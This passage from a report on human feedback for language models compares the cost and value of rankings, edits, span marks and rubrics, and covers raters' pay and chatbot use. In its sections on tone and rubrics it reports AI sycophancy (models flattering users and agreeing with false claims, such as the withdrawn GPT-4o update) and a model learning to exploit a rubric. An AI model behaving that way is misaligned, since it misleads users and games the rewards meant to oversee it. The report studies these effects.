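Findings about interfaces apply only partly to prose. A designer can compare two screens at a glance, but a rater has to read two responses before choosing between them, so ranking saves less time with text. Ranking text is probably also less noisy, since the experts who compared research reports agreed far more often than these designers and researchers did.

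The study also avoided the question of whether an editor's work is good enough for a model to imitate. Designers don't usually write code, so their revisions existed only as images and trained only the reward model. People who edit text produce the same kind of output as the model, and developers can use it directly for SFT. The designers were also professionals doing a familiar task, who estimated that they spent a third of their working time on this kind of revision and only 9% on anything like ranking. The study is therefore good evidence for letting people who revise for a living revise responses, but much weaker evidence for having other raters do it.

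### Who does the work

Some raters have relevant training. Google began building a team of "super raters" in 2023, according to Goreja's (2025) summary of reporting by *WIRED*. The team includes writers, teachers and people from creative fields, with advanced degrees in particular subjects. They work for GlobalLogic and other contractors. Their tasks include editing, rewriting and testing responses from Gemini, Google's chatbot, to make them more reliable and more like a person's (HR Grapevine, *'Cut off'*, 2025).

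Revature, for example, prefers candidates with a master's degree in English, communications, journalism, linguistics, psychology or a related field in its job advertisement *Entry Level Super Rater*. That is more than a rater needs to pick the better of two answers. But Revature also warns that raters work to a timer. A tight limit may do little harm to a ranking, but it gives an editor a good reason to delete a weak paragraph instead of repairing it.

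Other trained writers do work that makes little use of their writing skill. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes a journalism graduate who could not find an entry-level staff job and became a data labelling analyst for Meta. He mostly checks whether AI-generated videos, prompts and opening lines meet quality standards. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that the people who train AI models include underemployed writers, professionals facing layoffs, full-time workers with a side job and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

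Companies can find people with degrees and writing experience, but neither guarantees good editing, which also takes restraint and a feel for what the user wanted. OpenAI tested InstructGPT's contractors on writing as well as ranking before hiring them, and companies could use a short editing test in the same way. *Llama 2* reports that the choice of vendor could markedly affect the trained model's performance, so a developer can't assume that one vendor's editors are as good as another's.

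It isn't clear how much the super raters' work affects Gemini. Google told TechCrunch that ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but are helpful in aggregate, according to an Android Authority article about raters having to judge subjects they didn't know. This could mean that Google uses ratings only to measure how well its models are doing, but it would also fit ordinary RLHF, where ratings affect the language model only indirectly. The statement doesn't cover responses that raters edit or rewrite, which could go directly into SFT.

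The jobs are also insecure, and a contractor who expects to leave soon has little reason to get better at editing. More than 200 contractors on Google's AI products lost their jobs in August 2025, and workers allege that this was part of an effort to silence protests over pay and conditions.

### Raters who use chatbots

Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that companies supplying OpenAI with contractors had dismissed several of them for using AI to do their work. OpenAI's contractors rate and critique ChatGPT's responses, checking among other things that they aren't too flattering. According to an internal document, the projects can involve more than ten thousand people. One contractor claimed that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. Another admitted using AI, saying they "just needed a little boost".

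Contractors who review other people's work may not use AI either, and their ban also covers the writing assistant Grammarly and AI translation. They can't use AI-detection software, which the instructions describe as unreliable, so they look for repetitive wording, too many dashes and work finished very quickly. They must not tell the person what made them suspicious. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said that its contracts prohibit using language models and that it removes anyone it catches.

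None of this shows how many raters use chatbots for their work. *Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI* (Benja, 2026), an Albanian summary of a *New Scientist* investigation, reports that many people paid to train advanced models do so, but gives no rate. Better figures exist for people who answer online surveys. In 2025, Xu and Malkin paid 250 people to complete a survey about drones and recorded their keystrokes, pasting and switching between browser tabs (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). They estimated that fewer than 10% of participants recruited through Prolific used a language model, compared with over 80% of those from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They also cite an earlier estimate of 33% to 46% for Mechanical Turk workers who had to write summaries, a task more like a rater's.

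Researchers who buy written work have noticed the problem too. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 of them, including 100 who had collected free-text answers from online workers. Of those 100, 44 had seen answers that they believed a model had written. The share was 60% among people with more than five years' experience, perhaps because they had run more studies or were better at spotting it. (Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of this survey.)

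These figures can't be applied directly to raters, because survey respondents earn a dollar or two and face few checks, whereas OpenAI's contractors can lose their jobs. But the range from under 10% to over 80% suggests that model use depends heavily on where a company recruits. Asking people not to use models may also help in some settings. On Prolific, Xu and Malkin found no sign of model use among 50 people they had asked to avoid it. On Mechanical Turk, disabling copy and paste reduced model use but also made the data worse.

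A rater who cheats on rankings does limited damage. Cox also spoke to a contractor who sometimes chose responses at random and sometimes picked the worst on purpose. The contractor doubted this made much difference, because hundreds of others were rating too. That is roughly right for careless choices. Suppose 80% of honest raters would prefer Response A to Response B. If one rater in five chooses at random, A's share falls to 74%. It falls by the same amount if one in ten reverses their choice. In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two scores shrinks from about 1.4 to 1.0, but A still scores higher.

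Raters who consult chatbots are more of a problem than raters who click at random, because chatbot errors don't cancel out. If many raters consult the same chatbot, their rankings will share its biases, and collecting more rankings won't help. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' tests, a model judge often preferred a response that still had the fault a user had complained about. Apart from how long it took, a ranking also gives almost no evidence of whether the rater or a chatbot produced it.

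Even so, a copied edit passes on the chatbot's prose, while a copied ranking passes on only its choice. Suppose an editor pastes Response A into a chatbot, asks for a better opening, and gets "I'm so sorry to hear that. Setbacks like this can feel incredibly discouraging, but they don't define you." This is more suitable than congratulating the user, so a second rater would probably approve it. The developer would then have paid a person to replace one chatbot habit with another, and SFT would train the model on every word of the stock phrase.

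Other raters can't outvote a chatbot's edit either, because normally only one rater edits a given response, while several usually rank the same pair. Many chatbot edits together also push the model in one direction. Among the researchers who had seen model-written answers, about a third had noticed that different workers' answers were unusually similar, and many of those surveyed worried that such data would lose the variety they had paid for. A 2026 study by Abdulhai and colleagues, cited by Velutharambath and colleagues, found that a model can alter a text's meaning and voice even with light edits, which supports the ban on writing assistants.

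D'Oosterlinck and colleagues showed that model-written edits aren't always bad training data, and a weaker model might benefit if raters secretly used a stronger one. But a developer who wants model-written edits can generate them directly, choose the model and test the result. A company training a leading model gains less from the edits of a chatbot no better than its own, and it pays people to catch what such a chatbot would miss.

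Unlike ranking, editing lets developers check for cheating by looking at how the text was entered. Xu and Malkin found that copying and pasting were fairly reliable signs of model use, and they recommend recording keystrokes. An editor who makes a nine-word change by hand leaves a record of typing and deletions. If an editor pastes in a whole new response at once, a reviewer should ask where it came from. Someone could still retype a chatbot's suggestion, but retyping a long passage takes up much of the time that cheating saves.

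## What each kind of feedback costs

A rewrite costs more than a ranking, but how much more depends on the length of the response, the rater's wage and the amount of checking. For any kind of feedback, the cost of one training example is roughly:

cost per example = (hourly wage × (reading time + writing time) + cost of checking) ÷ usable examples per item

Writing time here is the time a rater spends on a task after understanding the text, whether clicking "A is better" or composing a new answer. Every task involves reading, but ranking requires at least two responses and editing only one.

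### Reading, writing and checking

When responses are long, raters spend most of their time reading. CH-Wang and colleagues' raters took 419 seconds to rank two long answers and 455 seconds to both rank them and mark them up, an increase of 9%. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of comments on computer code, helps explain why the increase was small. It estimates, from standard timings for mouse movements and keystrokes, that attaching a comment to a passage takes about 5 seconds once the reviewer has found the flaw. At that rate, the ten or so highlights per pair would take about 50 seconds, a little more than the 36 that CH-Wang and colleagues measured. A cautious buyer might allow for more than 9%, but even twice that would be small compared with the seven minutes spent reading and deciding.

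Raters can give reasons quickly only if they keep them short. For *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people took just under a minute to judge each response, then about five minutes to explain aloud how they had understood the conversation and reached their judgement. The researchers excluded pauses of more than 30 seconds from the judging time, which probably removed some silent reading, so the true gap may be smaller. Raters in *Help Me Write a Story* (2025) typed brief comments instead, taking a median of 82 seconds per item to assess feedback on a story and write a comment averaging 57 characters.

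When different people critique and edit a response, each of them must be paid to read it. Wang and colleagues divided the work this way, so at least four people read every edited response. Checking the work adds more readers. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier NVIDIA dataset, up to five people rated each response, and the researchers kept the three ratings that agreed best. The data company that supplied the raters then had at least two people review each annotation.

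Writing can be the quickest part of giving written feedback. In *Memento No More* (2025), an expert wrote hints to correct an AI agent's mistakes. Each hint took about 19 minutes, including five to read a failed attempt and two to write the hint. The expert spent most of the other 12 finding more cases of the same mistake and checking that the hint fixed them.

The number of usable examples is the easiest part of the formula to exaggerate. CH-Wang and colleagues got an average of 10.4 preference pairs from each marked-up pair of answers, one from the ranking and one for each disliked passage. Per preference pair, that makes marking more than nine times as fast as ranking. But they warn against simply counting pairs, and in their own results the extra pairs hardly improved the model.

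### Marking errors compared with correcting them

*Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020) measured how much effort corrections take and how they affect training. Ten native German speakers, eight of them students of translation or interpreting, worked on machine translations of English TED talks. Each marked the wrong words in 100 sentences, corrected another 100, and chose between the two tasks for each of 100 more. The researchers then trained one copy of the translation system on about 1,000 corrected sentences and another on about 1,000 marked ones.

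Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it, or 42 seconds more on average. Because a single sentence is quick to read, typing increased the total time by a much larger proportion than it would if raters had to read two long answers.

The researchers used supervised fine-tuning for the corrections. For the marks, they gave each unmarked word a weight of 0.5 and each marked word −0.5, so that training made unmarked words more likely and marked words less likely. Both methods raised the system's BLEU score from 23.9 to 24.6, but the corrections took about five times as long to collect. Training on a fifth of the corrections raised the score only to 24.1.

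BLEU may undervalue the corrections, because an editor may choose different words from those in the reference translation. Three bilingual judges therefore compared a sample of the new translations with the original system's. They preferred the correction-trained system's version 49.1% of the time and the original 34.7%. For the mark-trained system, the figures were 43.0% and 36.4%. The lead over the original was about twice as large with corrections, well short of five times. With a sample of only about 120 translations per system, chance could have strongly affected these results.

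The editors spent some of their time on unnecessary changes. When correcting, they left only 3 sentences untouched, but when marking errors, they found nothing to mark in 273. They also missed real errors. The system had changed the software name "cadnano" to "Caboano", and an editor corrected other parts of the sentence but left the wrong name in.

Marks had weaknesses too. Raters couldn't use them to show that a word was missing or in the wrong place, and they agreed less about how much of a sentence was wrong when marking than when correcting (0.20 versus 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement). Given the choice, they marked 62% of sentences rather than correcting them, but six of the ten raters said they generally preferred correcting.

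The translation system in this study was a small network that had to learn from marks without seeing the right words. A modern language model can supply those words itself. *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation* (2024) tried this by having three professional translators mark errors for a model to correct.

### What raters earn

The rater's wage varies far more than the time a task takes. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey of 160 data workers in the United States, found a median wage of $15 an hour for a week of 29 paid hours. Two-thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for that time. Three unpaid hours a week would reduce that wage from $15 to about $13.60 an hour.

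Google's raters surveyed their own pay and published the results in the Alphabet Workers Union's *GlobalLogic Pay Parity Letter* (2025). Generalist raters averaged $17.47 an hour and super raters $21.85. The Guardian reported similar starting rates of $16 and $21 in September 2025, in an investigation that Casilli (2025) reproduces in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*.

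Google's suppliers were therefore paying super raters only about 25% more than generalists. According to the letter, people had turned down jobs as editors and reviewers because they would have had more responsibility for the same pay. One rater told The Guardian that her time limit for reading, fact-checking and rating responses of about 500 words had fallen from 30 minutes to 15. Raters would hardly have time to rewrite a response carefully within that limit.

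Other companies pay more. In December 2025, The Verge's *Feeding the machine* reported that Surge AI, one of the largest suppliers of training data, paid around $30 an hour. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* describes a project that paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer scientific questions, each of which took about two hours. By October 2026, Bianet was reporting specialist rates of $150 an hour and higher. That month, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* reported that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour, though companies offer advertised rates like this to only a few people, so they don't show what most workers earn.

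Average earnings look much lower. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is about $133 each per day, less than three hours' pay at $50 an hour.

Rates can also fall without warning. *You Could Be Next*, a March 2026 article reposted as *你可能會是下個目標*, describes a writer who joined Mercor after seeing an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour. She spent several hours per task writing prompts, ideal responses and checklists for judging them. The nearly identical project that replaced this one was harder and paid $8 an hour less. On another project, Mercor cut the rate for the same video-tagging job from $21 to $16. Such cuts make a dataset cheaper but encourage skilled people to leave or hurry.

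### What $10,000 buys

At $25 an hour, a wage between the super raters' average and Surge's rate, $10,000 buys 400 hours of work. The table uses CH-Wang and colleagues' timings for the first two rows and an assumed 20 minutes for a rewrite. That assumption is plausible for a response of several paragraphs, because correcting 15 sentences at the translation study's 42 extra seconds each would add more than ten minutes to the reading time. The last row uses the pay and time that The Information reported. These figures cover only wages, and a developer would also pay the data company's margin.

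| Task | Time per item | Hourly wage | Cost per item | Items for $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 419 seconds | $25 | $2.91 | 3,440 |
| Ranking with span marks | 455 seconds | $25 | $3.16 | 3,165 |
| Rewrite, general rater | 20 minutes | $25 | $8.33 | 1,200 |
| Rewrite, specialist | 20 minutes | $100 | $33.33 | 300 |
| Expert answer to a hard question | 2 hours | $100 | $200 | 50 |

To break even, a general rater's rewrite has to improve the model about 2.9 times as much as a ranking does, or 2.6 times as much as a ranking with marks. A specialist's rewrite has to improve it about 11.5 times as much as a general rater's ranking. But if only a specialist can tell which response is right, the developer has to pay $100 an hour for rankings too, and the specialist's rewrite then has to improve the model only about 2.9 times as much as a ranking. High wages are therefore a weaker argument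 against rewriting on specialist subjects than they seem.

The difference in raters' time shrinks further when both kinds of feedback are checked. If three people rank each pair, as in many datasets, one label takes 1,257 seconds, slightly more than a 20-minute rewrite. Checking the rewrite with a blind comparison against the original brings the rewrite's total to 1,619 seconds. A checked rewrite then has to be only 1.3 times as useful as a ranking by three people to justify the extra time.

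Small edits take even less time. An editor who reads one long answer and fixes two sentences might finish sooner than a rater who reads two long answers and chooses between them. With short responses, ranking is faster. Ranking the two driving-test responses might take half a minute, so even typing a nine-word replacement would add noticeably to the time, and the full rewrite could take ten times as long as the ranking.

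Studies differ widely on whether an edit or rewrite is worth its cost. In Wu and colleagues' study, each screen a designer revised was worth more than 16 rankings in training, on average. In Scheurer and colleagues' study of summaries, rankings helped more than summaries the raters wrote themselves, but only when they were used to pick from 64 drafts. Span marks need to add the least, only 9% of the value of a ranking, to be worth their cost. In CH-Wang and colleagues' test, revisions based on marks raised the model's Elo score nearly three times as much as rankings did, so marks could be far less effective and still be worth using.

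These ratios change as examples accumulate, because the thousandth example of any kind usually teaches a model less than the tenth. In the translation study, marking became the better use of raters' time only after about five and a half hours of work. A developer who already has a million rankings may gain more from a few hundred rewrites than expected from the break-even figures.

A model may be able to mark simple errors in place of human raters. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), crowdworkers took 129 seconds to mark up each text and cost about $500 per 1,000 texts, while OpenAI's o3-mini cost $3.60. On short texts generated from data, the better models mostly agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other. On spotting propaganda techniques, they agreed with experts only about half as well as the experts agreed with one another. Since the model costs less than a hundredth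 as much, it makes sense to save raters for faults that models miss.

### Paying once for a rubric

A rubric is a written list of what a good answer to a particular prompt must contain or avoid. One for the driving-test message might read:

- Sympathises briefly, without congratulating the user: 2 points
- Suggests looking for faults that recur across the three tests: 3 points
- Says what to do if the faults are all different: 2 points
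- Suggests booking a test now if waiting times are long: 1 point
- Blames the user: −3 points

Response A would score 3, its edited version 5 and the full rewrite 7, while Response B would score −3. A model judge can apply the rubric to every response the language model produces during reinforcement learning and use the total as the reward. The rubric is therefore a critique written in advance that also covers future responses, while an ordinary critique of Response A applies only to that response.

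Professional rubrics take much longer to write than this one. *Feeding the machine* reports that rubric writers told The Verge it is not unusual to spend ten hours or more on one. At the same wage, the money for ten hours of work would buy about 86 rankings or 30 rewrites. If a rubric costs $1,000 and the language model writes 1,000 responses to its prompt during training, that comes to $1 per response, plus the cost of running the judge.

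A reward model trained on rankings is reusable too, even on new prompts. Companies buy rubrics anyway because a rubric states the reasons that would otherwise have to be inferred from rankings. They also hope detailed criteria will improve models' legal briefs and consulting reports, as automatic checks have improved their mathematics and programming. Data suppliers told The Verge that AI companies order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for one training run. At ten hours each and $100 an hour, 50,000 rubrics would cost $50 million. By comparison, investors and industry insiders estimate AI companies' spending on training data in 2025 at over $10 billion.

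*Autorubric* (2026) gives some idea of what a small set of rubrics can do. The researchers took 402 prompts, each with about seven criteria written by experts, and trained a model on four-fifths of them. On the other 81, the number of responses that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30, and responses became a third shorter. But the average score rose only from 0.756 to 0.795. The researchers had also used the same 81 prompts to choose the best version of the model, which tends to inflate the result.

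Adding up points also hides differences between responses. In the driving-test rubric, Response A earns its 3 points for the advice about recurring faults. A response that offered sympathy and a tip about booking, but left out that advice, would also earn 3. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out this problem and propose a statistical model that accounts for which criteria a response meets. They also note that grading costs rise with the number of criteria, because longer rubrics need more requests to the judge.

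A fixed rubric can also go out of date as the model improves. *DR Tulu* (2025), a project that trained a model to write research reports, treats a small fixed list of criteria as inadequate for questions with many good answers. It also warns that if another model writes the rubric without looking anything up, the model being trained can learn to exploit it. During training, the researchers had a model propose new criteria based on the latest responses, and they dropped criteria that no longer separated good responses from bad ones. A company that relies on human experts would have to pay them to make similar updates.

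One way to reduce the cost is to have a person write a good answer and a model turn it into a rubric. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) does this for questions in medicine and science. A model reads each reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall. A specialist's $33 rewrite could be used the same way. The developer would still need someone to check the criteria, but would get an example for the model being trained to imitate and a way to grade its attempts.

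## What changes in tone and style

A rater who chooses Response A for its advice can also reward its misplaced congratulations. One such choice has little effect, but over a million rankings, any trait that the preferred responses tend to share can become part of the model's style, even if raters didn't notice it.

### Traits that win

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, searched seven preference datasets for such traits, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics. They didn't choose the traits in advance. A small neural network broke down the difference between the two responses in each pair into a few recurring contrasts, and GPT-5 described each contrast in words, such as "uses emojis". The researchers then estimated how much each trait changed a response's chance of winning, after allowing for differences in length. Some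 of the results:

| Dataset | Trait | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (public votes on chatbots) | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's crowdworkers) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | Optimistic, with no criticism | +12 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
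| PRISM (conversations on contentious subjects) | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |

These are correlations, and a reward model can apply them where they don't hold. When Movva and colleagues read examples of the responses about sustainability that raters had disfavored so strongly, they found that the topic wasn't relevant to what the users had asked. Hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain the result, since three-quarters of Community Alignment's raters describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on those labels might penalize the topic even where it matters. Similarly, a model trained on HH-RLHF could learn never to sound unsure.

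The datasets also contradict each other. LMArena's voters like an informal tone, which is what PRISM's raters dislike most. Developers often mix datasets, so the resulting model learns from people with conflicting preferences.

A ranking can only reveal a preference about something that differs between the responses. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and vary mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's responses came from one model, which the researchers had prompted to express diverse values, so they vary more in subject and less in style. If every response in a dataset opened with congratulations, rankings could not discourage this, but an editor could delete the congratulations starting with the first response.

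### Flattery

The best-known side effect is sycophancy, which covers both flattering users and agreeing with them when they are wrong. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five assistants tested. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake 98% of the time.

To test whether raters' choices could be responsible for sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF for 23 traits, then used the labels to predict which response raters had preferred. The predictions were right 71.3% of the time, about as often as those of a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But no single trait changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters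 also favoured truthful responses. When the researchers optimised responses against the reward model behind Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a model grade how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid, since agreement isn't a fault when the user is right. In HH-RLHF, the response that agreed more with the user won 35.5% of the time and the one that agreed less won 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena (listed above as LMArena) and only 1.5 in Community Alignment. In many cases, the winning response agreed with a claim that was true.

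Cases in which the user was wrong are more worrying. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, while Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred the less agreeable response. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Chatbot Arena's voters pick whatever they like, while Community Alignment's raters may be thinking more about values. If so, a company could still collect rankings and reduce flattery by changing whom it asks and what it asks them.

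On 28 April 2025, OpenAI began to withdraw a GPT-4o update that it had finished releasing three days earlier, because the update flattered ChatGPT's users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable responses. The company believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI had earlier attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

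Like a ranking, a thumbs-up judges a whole response at once, though it comes from a user instead of a paid rater. The small group of users who tried the update before its release liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, though nobody explicitly reported flattery. OpenAI released the update because of the users' approval and later called this the wrong decision. The testers' vague comments had been a better guide than the users' approval. The episode is strong evidence that training can make a model flatter people, but because OpenAI changed several things at once, it doesn't show how much the thumbs-up ratings contributed.

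### Length and familiar phrasing

Movva and colleagues adjusted for length because a preference for longer responses is well known in many datasets. Without that adjustment, traits closely tied to length appeared among the preferences they found. A longer answer is often better because it contains more useful information. But a reward model may reward padding too, and a language model can add padding far more easily than useful information.

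Formatting can spread in a similar way. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points reduced a response's chance of winning by 48 points, but the researchers estimate that 18% of the raters prefer paragraphs. A model trained on everyone's choices would tend to give those people bullet points too, perhaps even in reply to someone who has just failed a driving test and wants a more conversational answer.

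The pull towards familiar phrasing is harder to notice. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people like text that is easy to process, so raters favour the more conventional of two equally good responses. Leaving out a noise term, they write the reward as:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x)

Here r_true is how good the response really is, and π_ref is the probability that a pretrained model gives it, used to measure how typical the text is. If α is above zero, raters give extra credit for typical text. The researchers tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored responses individually. Among 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, the response rated more helpful tended to be the more typical one. They estimated α at 0.57 using one pretrained model and 0.65 using another.

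Reinforcement learning would then exaggerate the preference. If β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the ideal result of training is:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose the starting model has three equally good ways to open its reply to the learner driver, one with a probability of 50% and the others with 25% each. The exponential term is the same for all three, so only the power γ changes their relative probabilities. If α equals β, γ is 2 and the probability of the most common opening rises to 67%. If α is four times β, γ is 5 and the probability rises to 94%. Nearly every learner driver would then get the same first sentence, although each rater only slightly preferred it.

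Of two responses with equal scores for correctness, the one with more familiar wording may also be clearer, in which case raters are right to prefer it. HelpSteer's raters scored responses one at a time, so the bias toward familiar wording isn't limited to ranking. It could also affect someone checking an edit, who might reject a fresh phrase in favour of a stock one.

Some of the lost variety can be recovered without raters. Zhang and colleagues found that a model asked five times for a joke about cars gave the same joke each time. When they instead asked models for several responses along with their probabilities, variety in creative writing increased by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), preference training has been found to narrow a model's output, but SFT can increase or decrease variety, moving it towards that of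 the target text.

### Naming the fault

Tone suits critiques and edits because the problem is often in one or two sentences of an otherwise good answer, and a rater can usually describe it without specialist knowledge.

Other faults of style are visible only across many responses. Someone who reads one reply that ends by offering further help will probably leave the offer in, and will want to cut it only after reading fifty such replies. Editors who regularly read one model's responses can more easily notice such habits, and a company can collect their observations in a guide for everyone else.

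OpenAI uses written guides and critiques to adjust ChatGPT's tone. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports that hundreds of contractors read real users' conversations, summarise what they think the user is asking for, and then rate and critique several responses. One guide asks for a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Internal documents show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and not to describe itself as though it were human. Writing the summary probably helps, because a contractor who has just noted that a user is fed up about failing and wants to pass next time is more likely to notice misplaced congratulations. OpenAI has not published the project's effect on ChatGPT.

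Written instructions to be warm can make a model wrongly agree with users more often. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, using a model judge whose rubrics emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 training steps, it wrongly agreed with users 2.95 percentage points more often than when the rubrics played those values down. The researchers had chosen values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random moved the results in both directions. Even so, contractors need examples of what "appropriately" means in OpenAI's guide; for example, "Sorry to hear that" is warm enough for the learner driver.

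### What professional writers changed

Fiction and essays provide better evidence on edits to style. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, began by asking eight people with training in creative writing to edit 25 model-written paragraphs each and describe every fault in their own words. The researchers reduced the resulting 50 descriptions to seven types. They then hired 18 writers, three of whom had taken part in the first stage, to edit 1,057 paragraphs using those types. The paragraphs came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, and averaged 205 words. The writers made 8,035 edits:

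| Type of fault | Share of edits | What the writers objected to |
|---|---|---|
| Awkward word choice and phrasing | 28% | "Seemed to hover" where "hovered" would do |
| Poor sentence structure | 20% | Run-on sentences and missing transitions |
| Unnecessary exposition | 18% | Explaining what the reader can infer |
| Cliché | 17% | A realisation that settles "like a heavy blanket" |
| Purple prose, lack of specific detail, inconsistent tense | 17% together | Ornate language, generalities, shifts between past and present |

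The writers put only ten edits in the "Other" category. Of all their edits, 74% replaced text, 18% cut it and 8% added to it. All three models had much the same faults, even though the prompt included instructions to avoid clichés and ornamental language. "Unspoken" appeared in about 15% of their paragraphs. One writer emailed the researchers about how often things "seemed to" happen in the models' prose, a habit that people notice only after reading a lot of it. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the models' wordiness partly to raters' preference for longer text.

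Editing was fairly cheap, at about $4 per paragraph. Writers earned $100 for a batch of 25 paragraphs, which typically took three hours, or about seven minutes each.

Twelve of the writers later ranked three versions of a paragraph: the model's original, another writer's edit, and a model's edit. They ranked them without knowing how the versions differed, and no one judged a paragraph they had seen before. In 600 rankings, the writer's edit came first 65% of the time and had an average rank of 1.5. The model's edit averaged 1.99 and the original 2.51. Models could therefore noticeably improve their own style, but less than professional writers could.

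The model rewrote faulty passages that it had found itself in half of the paragraphs and that a writer had marked in the other half. Its edits averaged 1.99 in both cases, so the writers' marks made no difference. This counts against having raters mark faults of style and leaving the rewriting to a model, and suggests that the writers contributed most through the words they chose. But the two halves used different paragraphs, and the writers hadn't explained their marks. Today's models may also make better use of such marks.

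The models were good at simplifying ornate prose but bad at adding specific detail. In a story about a woman kept awake by noise, a writer added the thought that someone else must be awake too, while the model added that the thumping was almost hypnotic. Advice to a learner driver probably depends less on invented detail. A model given a short note can fix most of the problems with Response A's style by cutting.

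### Training on the writers' edits

None of this involved training a model on the edits. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, took that step with an enlarged collection of 1,282 original and edited paragraphs. They used 1,000 of these to train reward models, which learned both that the edited version was better and what scores the writers had given each version. They then tested the reward models on 4,729 judgements of writing quality from five datasets. The table shows how often the best one agreed with those judgements, alongside two OpenAI models that had no such training:

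| What people compared | Trained on edits | o3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and model-written text | 99.8% | 67.7% | 7.5% |
| Long stories by people or models | 80.6% | 85.4% | 56.2% |
| Model paragraphs and edited versions | 72.6% | 41.4% | 37.8% |
| Two texts by people | 67.3% | 67.5% | 47.7% |
| Chatbot responses, judged by the public | 51.0% | 59.6% | 55.4% |
| Average of the five | 74.3% | 64.3% | 40.9% |

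The first row overstates how good the edit-trained model is. A program that only detects AI-written text scored 100% there, so a model can do well on it without judging quality. Without that row, the edit-trained model averages 67.9% and o3 averages 63.5%. The edit-trained model's clearest gain is on edited paragraphs, the task most like its training. GPT-4o did worse than chance on that task, so a developer who used it to check the writers' edits would have thrown out many good ones.

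Chakrabarty and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to find and rewrite faults as the writers had. For each of 100 drafts, a fine-tuned model produced 20 edited versions, and the researchers discarded any that the reward model scored below the draft. Nine professional writers then ranked the draft, the highest-scoring version and another remaining version picked at random. The highest-scoring version had the best average rank, 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random version and 2.26 for the draft. When two versions' scores differed by more than a point, the writers preferred the higher-scoring one 72.2% of the time.

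A system trained on a thousand human edits can improve a model's prose, and most of the improvement came from choosing among many attempts. Scheurer and colleagues found much the same with summaries. But the first system edits drafts that a model has already written. The researchers who built it didn't train a chat model against the reward model to see whether its first drafts improved, so that benefit is still an inference. CH-Wang and colleagues trained a model on revisions and found that people preferred its answers, but they measured overall preference, not tone.

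### Whose taste

Professional editors don't agree on what needs changing. When three of the 18 writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, one averaged 9.4 changes per paragraph and the others 6.0 and 6.3. The overlap between the passages they chose to edit was 0.57, where 1 means identical choices, and only 0.23 when the type of fault also had to match. One writer gave the original paragraphs a median score of 7 out of 10, and another gave them a 2. A model trained mostly on the harsher writer's edits would learn to edit almost everything.

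A few people can easily dominate a small dataset. Five of the writers edited 598 of the 1,057 paragraphs, or 57%. Chakrabarty and colleagues think the differences between editors protect against uniform prose, which is reasonable if there are enough editors and none does too much of the work.

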